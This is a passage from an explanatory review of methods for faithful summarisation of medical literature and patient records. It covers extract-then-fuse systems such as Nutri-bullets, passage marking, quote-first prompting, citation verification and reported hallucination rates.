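The first sum counts the words picked. The second counts the switches between picked and unpicked words. With λ₁ and λ₂ both set to 1, picking the eight words from "improve" to the end of the flaxseed sentence adds a penalty of 8 for length and 1 for the switch at the start, a total of 9. Picking only "flaxseed", "improve", "health", "lowering" and "triglycerides" adds 5 for length and 9 for switches, a total of 14. The penalty therefore favors the readable phrase, even though it is longer.

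Shah and colleagues added the loss term L(z, e_i, e_j). A parser, a program that analyses grammar, finds the verb phrase containing the health condition, and the loss grows as the span moves away from that phrase. They report that this made training more stable and gave better spans. It is also why the flaxseed span starts at its verb and does not name the food.

The extractor would probably drop the words "in adults with high cholesterol", because they don't help predict "decrease" and they make the span longer. It would drop "may" for the same reasons, so a later stage would have to restore the caution.

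Small extractors of this kind remain competitive with LLMs. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about research papers using only exact passages from them. Several models were tested on finding the words that researchers had marked as relevant. They were scored by F1, which penalises both missing and unnecessary words. A model with 150 million parameters scored 53.6 out of 100, while the best LLM extractor scored 48.7. Neither model closely matched the researchers' selections, so a system that quotes its source exactly can still choose the wrong passage.

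### Labels in place of summaries

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where companies and researchers pay for small online tasks, labelled the data used to train the tagging and labelling programs. After passing tests that Shah and colleagues had answered themselves, the workers highlighted entities in a text and then listed the relations between them. Three workers labelled each item, and the majority's label was used.

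Annotators produced about 91,000 entity labels, 34,000 relation labels and 7,000 labels for whether a text was positive, negative or neutral about a food. Most came from the scientific abstracts, including 83,543 of the entity labels and 28,088 of the relation labels. The rest came from Healthline summaries. Annotators agreed well on the abstracts, with a mean kappa of 0.75 for entities and about 0.8 for relations.

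Labels can partly replace summaries as training data because they are much easier to produce. A worker can decide whether a passage reports that flaxseed lowers cholesterol without comparing studies or judging which findings matter to the public. There were more than eighteen relation labels from the abstracts for every Healthline training summary. Labels from one topic can also help with another. The BreastCancer summaries had no labels, so Shah and colleagues used the programs they had trained on the abstracts and Healthline.

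| Part of the system | Main training material |
|---|---|
| Tagging entities and relations | Labels from crowd workers |
| Extracting spans | Relation labels |
| Selecting spans | Training pairs |
| Joining spans by constrained fusion | Wikipedia articles |
| Free writing from spans (second version) | Training pairs |

The system still needs human summaries to learn which findings are worth reporting. But selecting findings from a list is easier to learn than writing, and a poor selection is more likely to make the summary dull or irrelevant than to introduce invented content.

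### Selecting a few spans

The extractor runs on every relation, so even three abstracts can produce many spans. A policy network, which chooses one action at a time, selects the spans to keep. At step t, its state consists of the step number, the spans already selected and the spans that remain. It can select one of the remaining spans or choose STOP, so if the extractor found m spans and the network has selected t of them, it has m − t + 1 possible actions.

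The network gives each action a score, f, and turns the scores into probabilities:

π(z_i | s_t) = exp f(t, z_i, c_i*) ÷ Σ exp f(t, z_j, c_j*), summed over all available actions

Here s_t is the state, and c_i* is the already selected span most similar to z_i. Including c_i* lets the network give a span a lower score when the summary already has a similar one.

Suppose there are three candidate spans for flaxseed: the one about heart health, "lower total cholesterol", and one that gives a fall in blood pressure in mmHg. With invented scores of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5, and 0 for STOP, the probabilities are 0.51, 0.31, 0.11 and 0.07. Once the network has selected the heart span, the cholesterol span adds almost nothing. Its score might fall to 0 and the blood pressure span's to 0.3, while the score for STOP rises to 2.0, giving STOP a probability of 0.76. On Healthline, the network selected about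 two spans per summary.

Shah and colleagues could not train the network on correct selections, because no one had recorded which passages Healthline's writers used. They used reinforcement learning instead. The network tries a selection, receives a reward and adjusts its scores so that selections with high rewards become more likely. The reward has five terms:

| Term | What it measures | Weight |
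|---|---|---|
| R_e | Similarity between the entities in the selected spans and those in the reference summary | 1 |
| R_d | Whether every pair of selected spans has a similarity below 0.99 | 1 |
| R_s | How many selected spans are closer to the human summaries than a random span from the abstracts is | 1 |
| R_m | Meteor score of the whole selection against the reference summary | 0.75 |
| r_p | A deduction for each span selected | 0.02 |

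R = R_e + R_d + R_s + 0.75 R_m − 0.02 |C|

|C| is the number of spans selected. R_e can count each relation in the reference only once, so the network gains nothing from it by repeating a finding. R_m arrives only when the selection is complete, which lets the network learn that two spans work well together even if neither is the best on its own.

R_s rewards the network for choosing concise spans without numerical details, as Shah and colleagues intended. The blood pressure span in the example would probably miss this reward because it contains figures. Leaving out figures suits a general reader who wants one plain sentence, but it removes the information a doctor would look for first.

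None of the five reward terms measures whether the selected spans are faithful to the abstracts. The system relies on copying the source text for faithfulness and uses the rewards to select content that is relevant, varied and readable.

### Filling the gaps

The last stage has to turn the selected spans into sentences. For constrained fusion, Shah and colleagues adapted the Blank Language Model that Shen, Quach and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Blank Language Models*. This model starts from a text with gaps and repeats three steps:

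1. It chooses one of the gaps.
2. It chooses a word to put there.
3. It decides whether to leave a new gap to the left of the word, to the right, on both sides or on neither.

The model stops when no gaps remain. It can fill a gap with any number of words, but it cannot change the words that were there at the start.

The flaxseed text might begin as "Flaxseed extract ___ improve heart health by lowering cholesterol and triglycerides". The model fills the only gap with "may" and adds no new gaps, which completes the sentence. It could instead write "did", leave a gap to the right and fill that with "not". Every extracted word would still be in place, but the summary would contradict its source.

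An ordinary sequence-to-sequence model is worse than the Blank Language Model at preserving the given words. Shen and colleagues deleted between 10% and 50% of the words in posts from Yahoo Answers, a question-and-answer website, and had several models restore them. The Blank Language Model's output was always valid. One sequence-to-sequence model rewrote the whole post, and 15% to 41% of its outputs were invalid, for example because they had lost some of the given words. Another wrote only the missing words, and 28% to 47% of its outputs didn't fit the gaps.

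Its choice of words was hardly better, though. With a tenth of the words missing, it scored 86.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the original text, compared with 86.3 for the model that rewrote the whole post. In one post it wrote "earth" where the original had "universe". With half the words missing, it turned a question about where time goes when it flies into one about where time came from when it was created. The method therefore helps by keeping much of the text fixed, and offers no special protection against errors in the words it fills in.

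Shah and colleagues added limits on the words that can fill some gaps, depending on what stands on either side:

| Gap between | Words allowed |
|---|---|
| A food or nutrient and a health condition | Any word |
| Two foods | "like", "and" or a comma |
| A food and a nutrient | Forms of "contain", "include" or "consist" |

The limits are weakest where an error would do the most harm. A program that joins bananas to antioxidants can use only a few harmless verbs, but one that joins flaxseed to heart health can use anything, including "did not". Even the two limited types of gap can produce new gaps that accept any word. Shah and colleagues say this flexibility worked well in practice.

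These limits can therefore explain only a small part of the system's faithfulness. The main safeguard is that the model writes very little. In the finished summaries, 91% of the tokens came from the extracted spans. At that rate, the model would have written about four words of the 40-word banana summary.

In the second version, the Transformer receives the same selected spans but need not keep any of their words.

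### The results

Shah and colleagues tested the systems on 193 Healthline summaries and 19 BreastCancer summaries that they had kept out of training. The three baselines were the pointer-generator network of See and colleagues, GraphWriter and the Transformer that wrote the walnut sentence. This table gives the automatic scores for relations, in per cent:

| System | KG(I), BreastCancer | KG(I), Healthline | KG(G), BreastCancer | KG(G), Healthline |
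|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator network | 23 | 51 | 21 | 21 |
| GraphWriter | 0 | 69 | 0 | 3 |
| Transformer | 11 | 67 | 31 | 21 |
| Extraction, then free Transformer | 13 | 64 | 49 | 23 |
| Extraction, then constrained fusion | 96 | 88 | 52 | 40 |

GraphWriter's zeros on BreastCancer reflect meaningless output, which Shah and colleagues blame on the small training set.

Nearly all the gain in KG(I), the measure of faithfulness, came with the change in the writing step. Giving the Transformer extracted spans instead of abstracts raised KG(I) by 2 points on BreastCancer and lowered it by 3 on Healthline. Replacing the free Transformer with constrained fusion then raised it by 83 and 24 points, respectively.

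Extraction did make the BreastCancer summaries more relevant. KG(G) rose from 31% to 49% with free writing, and constrained fusion added only 3 more points. Each BreastCancer summary draws on about 19 abstracts, so finding the important passages helps more there than on Healthline, where extraction added just 2 points. This fits the earlier evidence that scattered facts cause omissions, which is clearer than the evidence that they cause fabrication.

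On Healthline, most of the gain in KG(G) came with constrained fusion, which raised it from 23% to 40%. Length may be part of the reason, since a longer summary has more chances to include the reference's relations. For bananas, constrained fusion produced a 40-word summary, while the free Transformer produced 17 words.

Constrained fusion also gave a more balanced picture of each food. Shah and colleagues counted how often a food's set of summaries contained both a positive statement and a negative or neutral one. On Healthline, this happened 83% of the time with constrained fusion and 28% of the time with each of the baseline Transformer and the free version.

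The three human raters scored faithfulness, relevance and fluency from 1 to 4. They gave constrained fusion the highest faithfulness scores on both datasets. On BreastCancer, its faithfulness and relevance scores were more than 50% higher than those of the next best baseline. Its relevance score averaged 3.11 on BreastCancer and 3.19 on Healthline, where the Transformers averaged about 2.9.

The raters also compared constrained fusion directly with the baseline Transformer, choosing the summary that conveyed more health information. They chose constrained fusion in 94% of comparisons on BreastCancer and 75% on Healthline.

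### Changing the selector

Shah and colleagues then changed the selection stage on Healthline while keeping constrained fusion. In one version, a simple classifier learned which spans matched the relations in the reference summaries and always picked two spans. They also trained the policy network without some of its rewards.

| Selector | KG(I) | KG(G) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier | 84 | 28 | 75 |
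| Policy network without R_m and R_d | 83 | 36 | 70 |
| Policy network without R_m | 89 | 33 | 91 |
| Policy network with all rewards | 88 | 40 | 90 |

The selector made a large difference to relevance. With the full policy network, KG(G) was 12 points higher than with the classifier, and the human relevance rating was 3.19 rather than 2.5. The reward for avoiding near-duplicates, R_d, increased diversity from 70% to 91%.

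KG(I) stayed between 83% and 89% throughout. Even the weakest selector with constrained fusion scored about 20 points higher than the best selector with free writing. Shah and colleagues credit R_m with improving KG(I), but their table shows KG(G) rising 7 points and KG(I) falling 1, so they appear to have swapped the labels here too.

A purely extractive summariser gave much less relevant results. Shah and colleagues set an existing program to copy two whole sentences, and its KG(G) was 26%, compared with 40% for Nutri-bullets. A full sentence from an abstract often contains unnecessary details, and it may depend on an earlier sentence to make sense. They give no KG(I) for this program, though it would be useful for showing how high KG(I) goes when a system only copies text.

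### How much KG(I) can settle

A KG(I) of 96% is less impressive than it looks because the design almost guarantees a high score. The system copies the words that express a relation, and the same programs find relations for both the system and the scorer. The score shows that the joining step rarely corrupts the relations inside the spans, but not that a reader would find the summary accurate.

The low scores are not very informative either. On Healthline, GraphWriter's formulaic summaries had a KG(I) of 69%. The free Transformer working from extracted spans had 64%, although it named the right food in all the published examples. On BreastCancer, the pointer-generator network that produced gibberish about oats scored 23%, more than either Transformer. If such texts can have a higher KG(I) than more readable summaries, the scores may also have failed to reflect an improvement from extraction.

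The differences that seem to show no benefit from extraction are also small. If the 193 Healthline summaries contained about 300 relations (an assumed figure), two equally faithful systems could easily differ by 4 points by chance. The BreastCancer comparison uses only 19 summaries.

In the human ratings, which are the independent check, extraction accounts for more of the improvement. The baseline Transformer received the lowest mark, 1, six times as often as constrained fusion did, and the free version received it three times as often as constrained fusion. Extraction alone seems to have halved the number of very bad summaries, and constrained fusion seems to have cut the remainder by two-thirds. Shah and colleagues attribute the low marks to hallucinated content and factual errors, but do not say which of the three criteria the marks were for.

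The published examples with individual ratings follow the same order. These are the marks for faithfulness:

| System | Dark chocolate | Whole grain | Pear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Extraction, then free Transformer | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Extraction, then constrained fusion | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Three examples chosen by the system's designers prove little, but they suggest what each step contributes. The baseline Transformer's summary for whole grains listed blueberries as a whole grain. With extraction added, the free version kept to the right food. It wrote that the soluble fibre in grains may reduce the risk of colon cancer, which was close to the sources. On dark chocolate, however, it fell back on stock phrases, writing of "anti-inflammatory effects for some people" and calling for more research. The raters gave that sentence full marks for relevance and fluency but the lowest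 mark for faithfulness.

Raters gave free writing 4 for relevance in all three examples, while constrained fusion received 3, 3 and 4. Free writing also produced shorter sentences that were easier to read. Constrained fusion was sometimes awkward; a summary for pears, for example, lacked a main verb.

### Why the free version did badly

The two versions of Nutri-bullets differ in their training data as well as their freedom to choose words. Constrained fusion used a model trained on Wikipedia, so it needed no health summaries. The free Transformer had to learn its task from the training pairs, and BreastCancer had only 104 of them. The Transformer's KG(I) of 13% may therefore result more from scarce training data than from free writing.

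The results on BreastCancer suggest the same. Extraction replaces thousands of words of abstracts with a few short spans, which largely removes the problem of long inputs and leaves the shortage of training summaries as the remaining difficulty. If scattered facts had been the main cause of the unsupported claims, KG(I) should have risen sharply. It hardly moved, and the free version still wrote about rice when given abstracts on oats.

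The baseline was also weak by later standards. Hoang, Bosselut and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Adaptation of Pretrained Transformers for Abstractive Summarization*, built it from an early 12-layer GPT model trained on storybooks. In their own tests, they cut each article to 512 tokens. Shah and colleagues do not state their limit. If they used the same one, the model received about a third of an average set of Healthline abstracts and 6% of an average BreastCancer set.

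With enough suitable training data, the same design stayed close to its sources without any fixed spans. Hoang and colleagues trained it on 287,227 news articles whose summaries reused much of their wording. After removing common words such as "the" from the model's summaries, they found that 97% of the remaining words appeared in the article in the same order, compared with 80% for the human-written summaries. A model that can write any word can still learn to copy nearly everything, but it isn't guaranteed to do so for a new article.

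The contrast between 13% and 96% shows that a small model with 104 examples lost the benefit of extraction when it wrote freely, not that any free writer would. The Healthline scores are a better guide because that dataset has 1,522 examples. On it, free writing scored 64% and fixed spans scored 88%. Nutribullets Hybrid, which keeps only the names of foods, nutrients and conditions fixed, scored 76% on Healthline data. The two studies divided the data differently, so the comparison is rough, but faithfulness on this measure rose with the amount of text the model could not change.

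Current LLMs can write from source text without training pairs, which removes the main disadvantage of the free version. In a related test, *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 LLMs sections of medical guidelines and 222 questions about heart disease, diabetes and related risks. The LLMs had to answer in their own words and attach an exact quotation to every claim. An LLM judge then decided whether the quotations alone supported each claim in full.

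| LLM | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims fully supported by their quotations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% |

Claude Opus 5 quoted its sources almost perfectly, but most of its claims included some detail missing from the quotations. The LLM had usually taken these details from other parts of the text it was given. When Zhang and colleagues searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%.

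That explanation would not apply to Nutri-bullets, because its writing step receives only the selected spans. If an LLM did the writing and added a detail missing from the spans, the detail would have to come from the LLM's training, even if it matched the abstracts. Another difference is that in the test of medical guidelines, the LLMs wrote each claim before attaching the quotation, so the quotations did not limit what they could write.

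## Selecting or marking source sentences before free generation

Extraction can also guide a model that writes the summary freely in its own words. The system may give the model only the selected text, as the second version of Nutri-bullets did, or it may mark the important passages in the full text. With an LLM, a developer can prompt the model to quote the source first and then summarize.

Selecting or marking source sentences first might lead a model to make fewer unsupported claims. It might also make the claims easier to check, because readers can see which sentences a summary came from. A design can have one benefit without the other. For example, a model that always cites the right sentence may still misreport it, although a careful reader could then catch the mistake.

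### Marking key passages in trial abstracts

Wallace and colleagues tried marking on their Cochrane reviews. A good summary of trials covers the patients, treatment, outcomes and main findings, and making BART learn to find these on its own seemed inefficient. One program, RobotReviewer, tagged the descriptions of patients, treatments and outcomes, and a second picked out the sentence that seemed to give each trial's main finding. The system put markers around these passages before passing the text to BART. In an abstract on cystic fibrosis, for example, it marked the finding that inhaled colistin, an antibiotic, "was superior to placebo treatment". BART still received the rest of the text and could write any word.

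The researchers compared five versions of the summariser. All five started from a BART model already trained on the BBC news summaries in which Maynez and colleagues found so much unsupported information. BART may therefore have learned to add such information before it was given any trial reports. Four of the versions were also trained on trial reports.

The doctor the researchers hired rated all five summaries for each of 100 reviews, in random order and without knowing which version had produced which. The doctor first saw only the summary and the topic, and rated relevance from 1 to 3 and fluency from 1 to 5. The doctor then saw the reviewers' own conclusions and rated factuality, meaning agreement with those conclusions, from 1 to 5. The table shows how many of each version's 100 summaries scored well.

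| Version | Relevance of 3 | Fluency above 3 | Factuality above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain input, no extra training | 96 | 90 | 40 |
| Plain input | 98 | 97 | 34 |
| Marked input | 98 | 96 | 54 |
| Large, reliable trials first | 96 | 93 | 46 |
| Marked, large and reliable trials first | 93 | 88 | 47 |

Marking raised the average factuality rating from 2.92 to 3.46 (p ≈ 0.001), and putting large, reliable trials first raised it to 3.33 (p ≈ 0.01). Both comparisons are with the plain version that had the same extra training, which isolates the effect of marking. Compared with the best plain version, which would matter more to a developer, the number of good summaries rose from 40 to 54. The second doctor, one of the authors, rated summaries for 20 reviews and also preferred marking, by 3.70 to 3.35, but with so few reviews the difference was not statistically significant.

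Combining sorting and marking did no better than sorting alone. Wallace and colleagues do not explain why, but the input limit may be responsible. If abstracts were taken from the top of the ranking, only about three of a typical review's ten trials would fit, so the markers could highlight only those three trials' findings. The unsorted version drew on every abstract, so it had more conclusions to mark.

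The markers around main findings probably helped more than the others, though nobody tested them separately. According to *LED down the rabbit hole*, the trials behind a Cochrane review contain about 213 descriptions of patients, treatments and outcomes, but the reference summary contains about four, so marking every description does little to show a model which ones to use.

This experiment is good evidence that marking brings summaries closer to expert conclusions. It is weaker evidence that marking reduces unsupported claims, because a summary could agree with the reviewers that a drug works and still include an invented dose. Even with marking, 46 of the 100 summaries were not rated above 3. Marking also did not make the summaries easier to check, since they had no links to the marked passages.

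### Selecting sentences on one topic

*TRACSUM* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset for testing both benefits, based on 500 abstracts of clinical studies of melanoma, a skin cancer. For each abstract, a system must write seven short summaries, covering the study's aims, participants, intervention, medicines, treatment duration, outcomes and side effects. It must also give the numbers of the sentences each summary relies on. If the abstract has nothing on a topic, the correct answer is "Unknown".

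The LLM Mistral Large drafted the 3,500 reference summaries. Three medical students and three language-processing researchers then rated them and revised the 741 that scored poorly or that the raters disagreed on. Most of the references are therefore LLM text that people approved without revising.

The researchers' own system, Track-Then-Sum, works as follows:

1. It splits the abstract into sentences.
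2. For each sentence, a classifier called the tracker estimates the probability that the sentence is relevant to the topic. The system keeps the sentence if the probability is above 0.5.
3. A second model, the summariser, writes a summary from the sentences that remain.
4. The system outputs the summary and lists those sentences as its citations.

A typical reference summary cites fewer than two of the abstract's ten or so sentences, so a good tracker removes more than four-fifths of the text. The summariser can still generate any text. Both are Llama 3.1 8B models fine-tuned on 400 of the abstracts.

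Chu and colleagues compared this system with two variants. In the end-to-end version, a single model received the whole abstract and produced the summary and citations together. In Sum-Then-Track, the summariser worked from the whole abstract, and the tracker then looked for sentences that matched the summary. They also tested several larger LLMs on the task, giving them two worked examples.

Claim recall is the share of claims in the reference that the summary also makes, and claim precision is the share of claims in the summary that the reference also makes. The citation scores do the same for cited sentences, but a citation counts only if the sentence supports at least one claim in the generated summary. These are the results for the other 100 abstracts, in per cent:

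| System | Claim recall | Claim precision | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track-Then-Sum, selected sentences only | 67.1 | 68.4 | 76.2 | 77.0 |
| Track-Then-Sum, with the full abstract as well | 79.8 | 67.2 | 74.6 | 75.0 |
| End-to-end | 80.1 | 64.1 | 72.6 | 71.2 |
| Sum-Then-Track | 81.2 | 58.1 | 62.2 | 66.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, prompted | 74.7 | 71.3 | 77.9 | 67.7 |
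| GPT-4o, prompted | 74.0 | 66.2 | 78.2 | 63.8 |

When the summariser was limited to the selected sentences, its claim precision was 4 points higher than the end-to-end model's, but its claim recall was 13 points lower. If the tracker misses a sentence, the summariser cannot faithfully report what was in it.

Giving the summariser the full abstract alongside the selected sentences recovered nearly all the lost recall and lowered precision by only about 1 point. Chu and colleagues suggest that the rest of the abstract explains abbreviations and technical terms. It also lets the summariser pick up facts that the tracker missed. Removing text seems to have contributed very little to precision, since the summariser did about as well when the selected sentences were only a guide, roughly like the markers in the Cochrane experiment.

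The extra text slightly weakened the link between summaries and citations. The tracker chose the same sentences in both versions, but citation precision fell from 77% to 75%, so a few of the cited sentences no longer supported anything in the summary. A summariser that is given the whole abstract can also use facts from sentences the system does not cite.

Selecting source sentences first had a clearer effect on citations than on claims. The two Track-Then-Sum versions had the highest citation precision of any system tested, well above GPT-4o's 63.8%. Their claim precision was lower than that of the larger Llama model, which had no tracker and no training for the task. A developer who wanted more accurate claims might have gained as much from using a larger model as from extracting sentences first.

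None of these scores directly measures the number of unsupported claims. Claim precision compares a summary with a reference of about 28 tokens, so a true statement from elsewhere in the abstract counts as an error if the reference omits it. An entailment model made the comparisons, and its scores on ten abstracts had only a 0.61 correlation with a human annotator's. In one case, the reference gave the number of patients as 533, and the generated summary said that "533 patients received" a combination of two drugs. The annotator counted the number of patients as included in the summary, but the entailment model did not.

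### Before, during or after writing

Many of the same researchers then tested the order of the steps with a single LLM in *PCoA* (Chu, Frihat and colleagues, 2026). They divided the content of abstracts from 152 randomised melanoma trials into sixteen topics, including blinding, funding and the comparison treatment. Two medical students wrote all 1,799 reference summaries without LLM drafts. For each summary, they marked the supporting sentences and the phrases within them that it used. A reader can check a highlighted phrase of about ten words faster than a whole sentence, and much faster than an abstract.

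DeepSeek-V3 did the task in three ways:

- **In separate steps.** One prompt asked for the relevant sentences and phrases. A second prompt contained only these and asked for a summary.
- **In one prompt.** The model listed the relevant sentences, extracted the phrases and then wrote the summary, with the whole abstract still in its input.
- **Summary first.** The model summarised the abstract, and a later prompt asked for the sentences and phrases behind the summary.

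Chu and colleagues describe the one-prompt method as attribution *during* writing. But their published prompt asks for the sentences and phrases before the summary, so it is really a quote-first prompt. That makes the experiment the closest thing to a controlled test of quote-first prompting on medical literature. The scores are F1 scores, which combine recall and precision and range from 0 to 1:

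| Method | Claims | Cited sentences | Cited phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate steps | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| One prompt, quotations first | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Summary first | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.48 |

Choosing the evidence first clearly improved the citations but hardly changed the claims. The claims were best when the model quoted first but still had the whole abstract, and almost as poor with separate steps as with no selection. The researchers conclude that identifying sentences and phrases beforehand can substantially improve the overall quality of summaries, but most of that improvement is in the citations.

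The wording of the prompts may explain part of the gain for phrases. A phrase counted as correct only if it also appeared in the summary, and only the prompt for the method with separate steps asked the model to include as much information from the phrases as possible. The experiment used a single model at a temperature of 0.7, and the researchers give no margin of error for the differences.

In one of their examples, a summary lost marks on the claim score because it included irrelevant material, not because it invented anything. The topic was the intervention in a small trial of GEN0101, a treatment injected into tumours. When DeepSeek wrote its summary first, it gave the doses correctly but also described the treatment's safety and its effects on the immune system, and it scored 0.36. With separate steps, the summary gave only the treatment and the two doses and scored a perfect 1. Selecting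 first was useful because it kept the model on the topic.

The share of claims that the cited sentences support would measure faithfulness more directly, but Chu and colleagues calculated it only for the one-prompt method. It was 70% or less for the comparison treatment, the findings and the funding. Their automatic checker was strict or mistaken in many cases, since it also failed to find support for some of the students' own claims. The same figures for the other two methods would have helped to show whether quoting first reduces unsupported claims.

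In both melanoma datasets, the models performed worst on results, the part of a trial that readers usually care about most. With the one-prompt method, DeepSeek's claim precision was 0.90 on funding and 0.30 on findings. Track-Then-Sum with the full abstract did best on treatment duration, but 69% of the test abstracts gave no duration, so the right answer was usually "Unknown". Under half of its claims about outcomes matched the reference. An abstract may devote several sentences to results, and a system has to select the ones that matter.

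The low faithfulness mark that raters gave GPT-4.1 for extracting first, in the comparison by Yuan and Zhang, is also discouraging.

### Who does the extracting

A poor extractor can make summaries worse, and a good one may help mainly because it is a better model. *LMU at PerAnsSumm 2025* (Agustoslu, 2025) describes an entry in a competition to summarise the public's answers to health questions on a Yahoo website. The answers mix facts with guesses and personal stories. Systems had to summarise them under five headings: causes, suggestions, experiences, questions and information.

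A version of Llama with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 2,236 examples, wrote every summary, and the four methods differed only in the input it received. In the first, it received the answers and summarised them directly. In the second, it also received a worked example. In the other two, a model first picked out the relevant passages under each heading, and the 8B model wrote from those. The 8B model itself picked the passages in one of these methods, and a 70B model with no special training picked them in the other.

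Two automatic checkers, AlignScore and SummaC, scored the summaries for factual consistency. The last column averages several measures of similarity to the human summaries.

| Input to the 8B model | AlignScore | SummaC | Average of the two | Similarity to human summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answers | 0.324 | 0.240 | 0.282 | 0.25 |
| The answers and a worked example | 0.226 | 0.226 | 0.226 | 0.21 |
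| Passages from the 8B model | 0.325 | 0.227 | 0.276 | 0.22 |
| Passages from the 70B model | 0.356 | 0.247 | 0.302 | 0.22 |

When the small model extracted the passages itself, factuality fell slightly. Agustoslu points out that the model had been trained only to write summaries, so it may have picked the wrong passages. When the 70B model extracted them, factuality rose by 0.02 over direct summarising, but similarity to the human summaries fell.

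That gain is weak evidence for extraction. The 70B model never wrote a summary directly, so the improvement may come from using a much larger model for half of the work. Its prompt asked for the important causes, suggestions and so on, and told it to think step by step, but didn't require it to copy text, so some of its "extracts" may have been paraphrases. The test set had only 50 questions, Agustoslu had already tried out the different methods on them, and no person checked the summaries. In Ramprasad and Wallace's experiments, adding an empty phrase changed similar scores by at least five times as much as this gain.

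Even a faithful summary of these answers might not be safe to follow. If someone on Yahoo recommended a useless remedy, the summary would list it under suggestions.

### Making sure the quotations are real

Quotations help readers only if they appear in the source. An LLM can change a word in a quotation or make up the whole passage. A reader who trusts the quotation marks may then be worse off than one who has no quotations.

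One solution is to force the model to copy. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that answers questions from retrieved documents and, when quoting, can choose only words that continue an exact passage of the source. Between 98.1% and 100% of its quotations were exact, depending on the model and the documents. An existing method that let the model write quotations freely often misquoted, and its answers were no more accurate.

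Another solution lets the LLM write the quotation and then checks it. In *Attributable by Construction* (2026), an LLM breaks each document into short claims and attaches a quotation to each. An ordinary program then locates the quotation in the document, because LLMs are bad at counting positions in a text. The program looks first for an exact match and then for a close one, and the system drops the claim if it finds neither. This loses some correct claims, but every remaining claim is linked to a real passage.

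Neither system was built specifically for medicine, but both would work on medical abstracts. In the banana example, either would prevent a model from quoting a sentence about walnuts and blood pressure, but neither protects the free text around a quotation. In Zhang and colleagues' test of medical guidelines, most of Claude Opus 5's claims went beyond the exact quotations attached to them.

Each claim in *Attributable by Construction* has to make sense outside its paragraph, so the LLM replaces words such as "it" or "the treatment" with names, and it can choose the wrong name. For example, if an abstract compares two drugs and then states that "the treatment reduced pain", the LLM might attach this genuine quotation to a claim about the wrong drug. A reader would have to check the surrounding sentences to notice the error.

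### Tracing each word to its source

*Automatically Summarizing Evidence from Clinical Trials* (Ramprasad, Marshall and colleagues, 2023) concentrates on making summaries easier to check. Its prototype, TrialsSummarizer, lets a user enter a condition, a treatment and an outcome. It finds matching trials in a database, ranks them by size and estimated reliability, and summarises the top five. The summariser receives only extracted passages describing the patients, treatments, outcomes and main findings, not the full abstracts.

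The team built two summarisers and trained both on the Cochrane reviews that Wallace and colleagues had collected. One was a standard BART model, adapted for long inputs, that received all the passages together. Its summary for oseltamivir, a flu drug, stated that the drug reduced the risk of adverse events and that there was no consensus on the best dose. Marshall, a doctor on the team, had to read all the inputs to check these claims. The first was accurate, but none of the extracted passages mentioned uncertainty about the dose.

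The other summariser has a separate output, or "head", for each of the four kinds of information. Each head receives only its own kind of passage and calculates its own probabilities for the next word. The model then combines them:

P(w) = Σ z_k × P_k(w), summed over the four heads

P_k(w) is the probability that head k gives to word w, and z_k is the weight of that head. The weights add up to 1, and the model recalculates them for every word.

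Suppose the summary so far is "Oseltamivir is", and the next word might be "effective". With these invented numbers, the word gets a probability of 0.46:

| Head | Weight | Probability of "effective" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Treatments | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Outcomes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Main findings | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.42 |

Most of that probability comes from the head for main findings, so if the user clicks on "effective", the program displays the trials' main findings. In the real example, Marshall could quickly confirm that these findings supported the word. Clicking on "complications" displayed the patient descriptions, which confirmed that the trials had included people at risk of complications.

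The weights show which kind of information most influenced a word, but not whether that information supports it. Every head can produce any word in the vocabulary, so the head for main findings might produce "effective" because Cochrane summaries often use the word. When asked about chloroquine for COVID-19, this model wrongly reported that the drug was effective. The design did not prevent the mistake, but users could discover it by clicking to see the trials' main findings.

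To correct such mistakes, the user can pick a template that states the right overall conclusion, such as no significant effect, and the model fills in the blanks for the patients, treatment and outcome. It fills each blank using the matching head and stops when the weights shift to a different head. As in constrained fusion, part of the text stays fixed, but here the system's designers wrote the fixed words, and a person has to decide which conclusion the trials support.

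The model with separate heads was no more accurate than the standard one. It scored 19.3 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, compared with 19.7 for the standard model. On a measure of whether a summary and its reference agreed about a significant effect, it scored 52.7, compared with 51.8. Any advantage it had was in checking, which Ramprasad and colleagues did not measure. Their evidence is a set of examples that Marshall worked through, and they call for a trial with users. Such a trial would be expensive because judging a summary of medical evidence takes expertise and a lot of reading.

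They judged both models unfit for medical use because both produced unsupported and incorrect statements. In one summary, the standard model wrote that ivermectin reduced hospital admissions and deaths from COVID-19, then wrote that there was insufficient evidence of this. In another, the model with separate heads treated weight loss as an undesirable effect of semaglutide in people with obesity. The interface carries a prominent warning that the summaries are unreliable and for research only.

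Both summarisers were small models fine-tuned on a few thousand reviews, so current LLMs would probably make fewer of these errors. A trial with users would still be necessary, because people tend to check less carefully when a system is usually right, and a highlighted source passage may reassure them even if they never read it.

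## Patient records: error rates and the effect of extracting first

A patient's record is usually harder to summarise than a set of abstracts because it may hold hundreds of notes, full of copied passages and abbreviations. An error in the summary can affect the patient's treatment. Some hospitals already use LLMs for this work, so there are error rates from real records as well as tests of extract-first designs.

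### How often the summaries contain errors

Kornblith (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo each summarise 100 randomly chosen adult visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco. Of GPT-4's summaries, 42% contained a hallucination, 47% left out clinically relevant information and 10% reported something inaccurately. A third had no errors, compared with a tenth of GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

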